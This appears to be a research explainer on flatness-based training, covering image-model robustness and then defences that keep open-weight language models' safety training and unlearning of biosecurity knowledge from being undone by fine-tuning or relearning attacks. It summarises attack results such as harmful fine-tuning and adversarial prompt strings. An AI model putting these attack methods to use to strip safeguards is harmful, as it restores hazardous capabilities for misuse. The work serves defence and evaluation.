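Suppose a team has data similar to CIFAR-10 and can lose at most two points of clean accuracy. Standard training reaches 94.6%, so the team needs at least 92.6%. SAM (94.7%) and weak adversarial training (94.5%) both meet this requirement, but adversarial training at 8/255 does not. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ₂ budget of 32/255, standard training classifies 5,170 of 10,000 images correctly, SAM 6,440 and weak adversarial training 8,450. The team should choose weak adversarial training if it has enough compute.

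The choice is closer on CIFAR-100. Standard training reaches 76.5%, so the minimum is 74.5%, and the weakest adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues tried reached 74.3%. A slightly smaller training budget would probably meet the limit. SAM with ρ = 0.4 has 4.4 points more clean accuracy than that network and 32.5 points less robust accuracy. If a share q of all images comes from an attacker using this small budget, and every error is equally costly, the two methods make the same number of errors when

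$$4.4\,(1-q) = 32.5\,q$$

which gives q = 12%. SAM is the better choice below that share and weak adversarial training above it.

A team facing a deliberate attacker can't assume that the attacks will stay small. With perturbations of up to 8/255, a model with standard training classifies essentially none of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training with early stopping raises that to about 5,440, and adding a million generated images raises it to 6,340. A larger network trained for longer with 50 million generated images reaches 7,070. If the team has no good image generator for its own data, AWP is worth trying first because it adds little compute.

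On CIFAR-10 itself, both teams could use Bartoldson and colleagues' public network. Its clean accuracy of 93.7% is within the first team's limit, and it classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked images correctly. Its drawback is its size, and an ordinary network that large would probably have higher clean accuracy than the 94.6% baseline used here. It also wouldn't protect the second team enough if the attacker needs only one success. With a 26% chance of success on each image, an attacker who tries three unrelated images succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, so the team would also need to limit repeated attempts.

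## Does flatness protect language models whose weights can be changed?

Training for flatness makes it harder to undo a language model's safety training or restore knowledge that its developers removed, but it rarely stops an attacker who keeps training. An attacker who targets an image model changes the input, so flat weights help only if their stability carries over to inputs. Fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on new examples, changes its weights, so resistance to weight changes addresses this threat directly.

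The threat arises with open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and fine-tune without supervision. It also arises when developers keep the weights but sell fine-tuning as a service, where customers upload examples and the provider runs the training.

### How further training undoes safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, often by training it on example refusals. This makes harmful answers less likely but may not remove the model's ability to produce them, and further training can make them likely again. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples, while the models kept their general abilities.

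Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but it is often just as fragile. In a relearning attack, brief training on a small part of the removed material can bring much of the rest back.

Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first updates on an unrelated task may avoid the weight directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends later updates into them. But when Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model on clean film reviews, only 1.3% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful.

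### Unlearning that survives nearby changes

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply SAM to unlearning. Let the forget loss be low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss be low when it has kept everything else. Their objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(w+v)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

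where λ sets the balance between the two. The inner search is SAM's usual single gradient step, which here looks for the nearby weights at which the model has recovered the most. The retain loss has no inner search, so the objective does not protect the remaining knowledge against weight changes.

The objective assumes that the attacker's loss is the exact opposite of the forget loss. A real attacker can choose a different loss, such as ordinary next-word prediction, whose most damaging direction may not be the one SAM guards against.

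Fan and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. They used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted texts as examples of bad answers. They then measured the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. Lower accuracy means better unlearning, and guessing gives about 25%.

| Relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with random weight noise | NPO with weight averaging |
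|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| 40 texts, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 20 texts, two passes | 60% | 37% | 54% | 39% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% | 58% | 57% |

SAM gave the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy in every test, but its advantage shrank as the attacker used more texts. With 60 texts, accuracy rose by 29 points with SAM and 37 points without it, so SAM prevented only about a fifth of the recovery.

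The benefit of SAM also depended on the unlearning method. RMU kept more general ability than NPO, with 57% accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 44%, but SAM hardly helped it. After relearning from 60 texts, RMU's WMDP accuracy was 64% without SAM and 60% with it. Fan and colleagues attribute this weakness to RMU changing only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them.

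The gains were similarly modest on copyrighted text. After relearning, models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books scored 67.5 for word-for-word recall with NPO alone and 58.4 with SAM added, down from 99.6 before unlearning. For BBC news articles, the scores were 56.6 with NPO alone and 51.5 with SAM, which is 88% of the original 58.3.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle both images and text, with the aim of removing hallucinations (details the model makes up).

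### Simulating the attack during safety training

Other defences change safety training itself. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs the outputs of the model's attention layers rather than its weights. At each training step, it finds the shift of a fixed total size that most raises the loss on example refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite that shift. Changing a layer's weights shifts its output, as in the single linear layer described earlier, so a model that tolerates such shifts may also tolerate the weight changes that cause them.

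Vaccine's gains were small. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a task in which 10% of the examples were harmful, then used a moderation model to flag harmful answers to new harmful requests. The share flagged was 55.2% when the model had first been through ordinary safety training and 48.2% when it had been through Vaccine. Vaccine roughly doubled the time for each step of safety training.

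Booster, a later method from the same group, simulates a harmful weight update. Let the harmful loss be low when the model readily gives harmful answers, and let g be its gradient. Booster minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(w)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(w-\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the drop in the harmful loss after one simulated step of length α. For a small step, it is about α‖g‖, so Booster flattens the harmful loss in the direction an attacker would follow.

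In a sentiment-classification task with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, the harmful score was 33.7% after ordinary safety training, 28.3% after Vaccine and 8.3% after Booster. With 2,500 examples, the scores were 75.3%, 73.8% and 50.9%. Booster made the safety-training stage take about three times as long, but did not slow down other stages.

In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four tasks with 20% harmful examples. The average harmful score was 33.6% after ordinary safety training, 40.9% after Vaccine and 19.0% after Booster. Booster kept its advantage in another group's tests, while Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training.

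The Antibody method also seeks a flat region of the harmful loss. Its flatness step is the same as Booster's, except that Antibody adjusts the penalty weight during training. On a mathematics task, flatness alone cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Giving suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4%, and training the model to refuse after a simulated attack lowered it to 1.2%. Booster scored 9.1% on the same task, so most of Antibody's advantage over Booster came from the two additions. Reweighting the examples requires control of the fine-tuning, which a developer gives up by publishing the model's weights.

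Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Vaccine and Booster. The combination produced the least harmful content by an automated score, while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate (50%). But they used only ten prompts and one training run per setting, so one answer changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

### Attackers who keep training

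Defenders usually choose the length of the attack in their own tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a defence called TAR, assumes an attacker with limited computing power and gives 500 fine-tuning steps as an example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that only delays the attacker therefore offers little protection once the weights are public. It may offer more in a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit the training.

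Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether defences hold when an attacker keeps fine-tuning the model. They applied six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SAM-based unlearning, to four open-weight models. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, 72 runs in all. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in every run, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

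One exception was VAA, which also trains against weight perturbations and kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker. SAM's designers had used it to remove biosecurity knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers in general, so their test did not quite match its intended use.

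That study used the same attack against every defence, varying only its length and learning rate. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned the attacks to each model. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, running 40 trials of the settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale.

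Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, including TAR, but none of the five used SAM. The toolkit also includes Booster and a variant of Vaccine. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defences of this kind largely fail against tuned attacks. An attacker who designed a new method around a particular defence might do better than one who only tuned an existing attack.

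### Beyond the trained radius

Fine-tuning can move the weights much further than the radius used in the defence. Fan and colleagues set this radius, ρ, to 0.01. An update that moves each of seven billion weights by 0.00001 has a length of 0.00001 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 0.84, which is 84 times the radius. Only part of such an update lies in directions that restore the knowledge, so SAM can still slow relearning. But the min-max objective does not cover updates that large, so any protection against them has to be shown by experiment.

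A larger radius can also damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep. When Fan and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 on the Harry Potter books, word-for-word recall after relearning fell from 58.4 to 53.0, but the score for that knowledge fell from 35.5 to 23.9. Booster is even more sensitive to the size of its simulated step. Its harmful score was 8.3% with a step of 0.1 but 72.4% with a step of 0.5, far worse than the 31.8% with no simulated step.

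Work on a different problem suggests why large perturbations cause trouble. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers for analogue chips, whose physical errors randomly disturb the weights. They compared SAM with training under random weight noise, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy at two levels of noise, σ, which they scaled to the size of the weights:

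| Training | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 77.2% | 47.1% |
| SAM, best fixed radius | 79.1% | 53.6% |
| SAM, radius rising during training | 79.5% | 60.2% |
| Random noise, best fixed level | 77.7% | 61.4% |
| Random noise, level rising during training | 78.3% | 65.3% |

Training with SAM worked best against small disturbances to the weights, while training with random noise worked best against large ones. With a large radius, SAM quickly moved the weights into a region where the gradients were so small that training stalled before it reached a low loss. Gradually increasing the radius during training reduced this problem and raised the best final radius from 0.3 to 1.0. Training with random noise worked best when the noise was stronger than the network would meet in use.

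A rising radius might therefore let defenders of language models train against larger weight changes. But chip errors are random, whereas an attacker's training pushes the weights in a harmful direction, so the results may not apply to such attacks.

### What a flat region preserves

Flatness protects whatever behaviour the training loss rewards. If the safety examples include refusals of harmless medical questions, training for flatness could make those mistakes harder to correct later. The same would apply to a flaw that the developers discover only after release.

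Booster has a related weakness, because its extra term penalises a drop in the harmful loss but not a low starting value. Suppose one model's harmful loss falls from 4 to 2 after the simulated step, and another's falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The extra term penalises the second model less, although that model was already more likely to give harmful answers. Only the ordinary safety loss counteracts this. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the Booster model started with a lower harmful loss than the model with ordinary safety training, but its loss fell more slowly during the attack.

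### Attacks through prompts

An attacker who can only write prompts cannot change the weights, so flatness again helps only if stability under weight changes carries over to input changes. There is little evidence that it does. SAM made a small film-review classifier somewhat harder to fool by replacing words, but that model only chose between two labels.

Fan and colleagues tried to recover unlearned knowledge by adding a string of text, found by an automated search, to prompts. The string considerably weakened unlearning with NPO alone, but had no measurable effect when they combined NPO with SAM or random weight noise. They suggest that NPO alone barely changes the first few words of an answer, which lets an attacker steer the model back to its old behaviour. Adding SAM changed those first words too.

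This result is encouraging but narrow. The paper's examples use the same string on the original model and both unlearned ones, so a search aimed at the SAM model might find a more effective one. One of the SAM model's answers was the letter n repeated, both with and without the attack. An attack that fails to recover knowledge in this way doesn't show that the model understood a manipulative request and refused it.

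Adversarial training on internal activations is a more direct defence against adversarial prompts. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for changes to the activations that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. A prompt can influence the later layers only through the activations, so a model that withstood every activation change up to a given size would withstand every prompt whose effect on the activations stayed within that limit. However, the model may also use capacity to resist changes that no prompt could cause.

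LAT does not reliably protect against weight changes either. It was one of the five defences on Llama-3-8B that Hossain and colleagues broke with at least one form of tampering. Neither their study nor the one by Fan and colleagues shows whether LAT or SAM protects better against prompt-only attacks, because the first did not cover such attacks and the second did not include LAT in its prompt tests.

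### Sharpness over rewordings of a prompt

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, use "textual sharpness" to mean how much worse a prompt performs when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. Their method, TARE, looks for a prompt p that solves

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{p'\in B(p,\rho)} L(p')$$

where B(p, ρ) is the set of rewordings close in meaning to p, and L is the model's average loss on a task. One language model proposes rewordings, TARE finds the one that performs worst, and an optimiser uses it to suggest a better prompt.

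Suppose a prompt for counting objects has an error rate of 10%, but one rewording raises it to 40%. Another prompt has an error rate of 15%, and no rewording raises it above 18%. TARE selects the second prompt, just as SAM selects weights with a slightly higher loss in a flatter region.

TARE resembles sharpness-aware minimisation only in its min-max form. It needs no gradients, and its radius measures differences in meaning, not distance in weight space. It also considers only rewordings that keep the task the same, whereas an attacker can write anything. Because TARE never changes the model's weights, a prompt with low textual sharpness can run on a model whose safety training a short fine-tuning run would undo.
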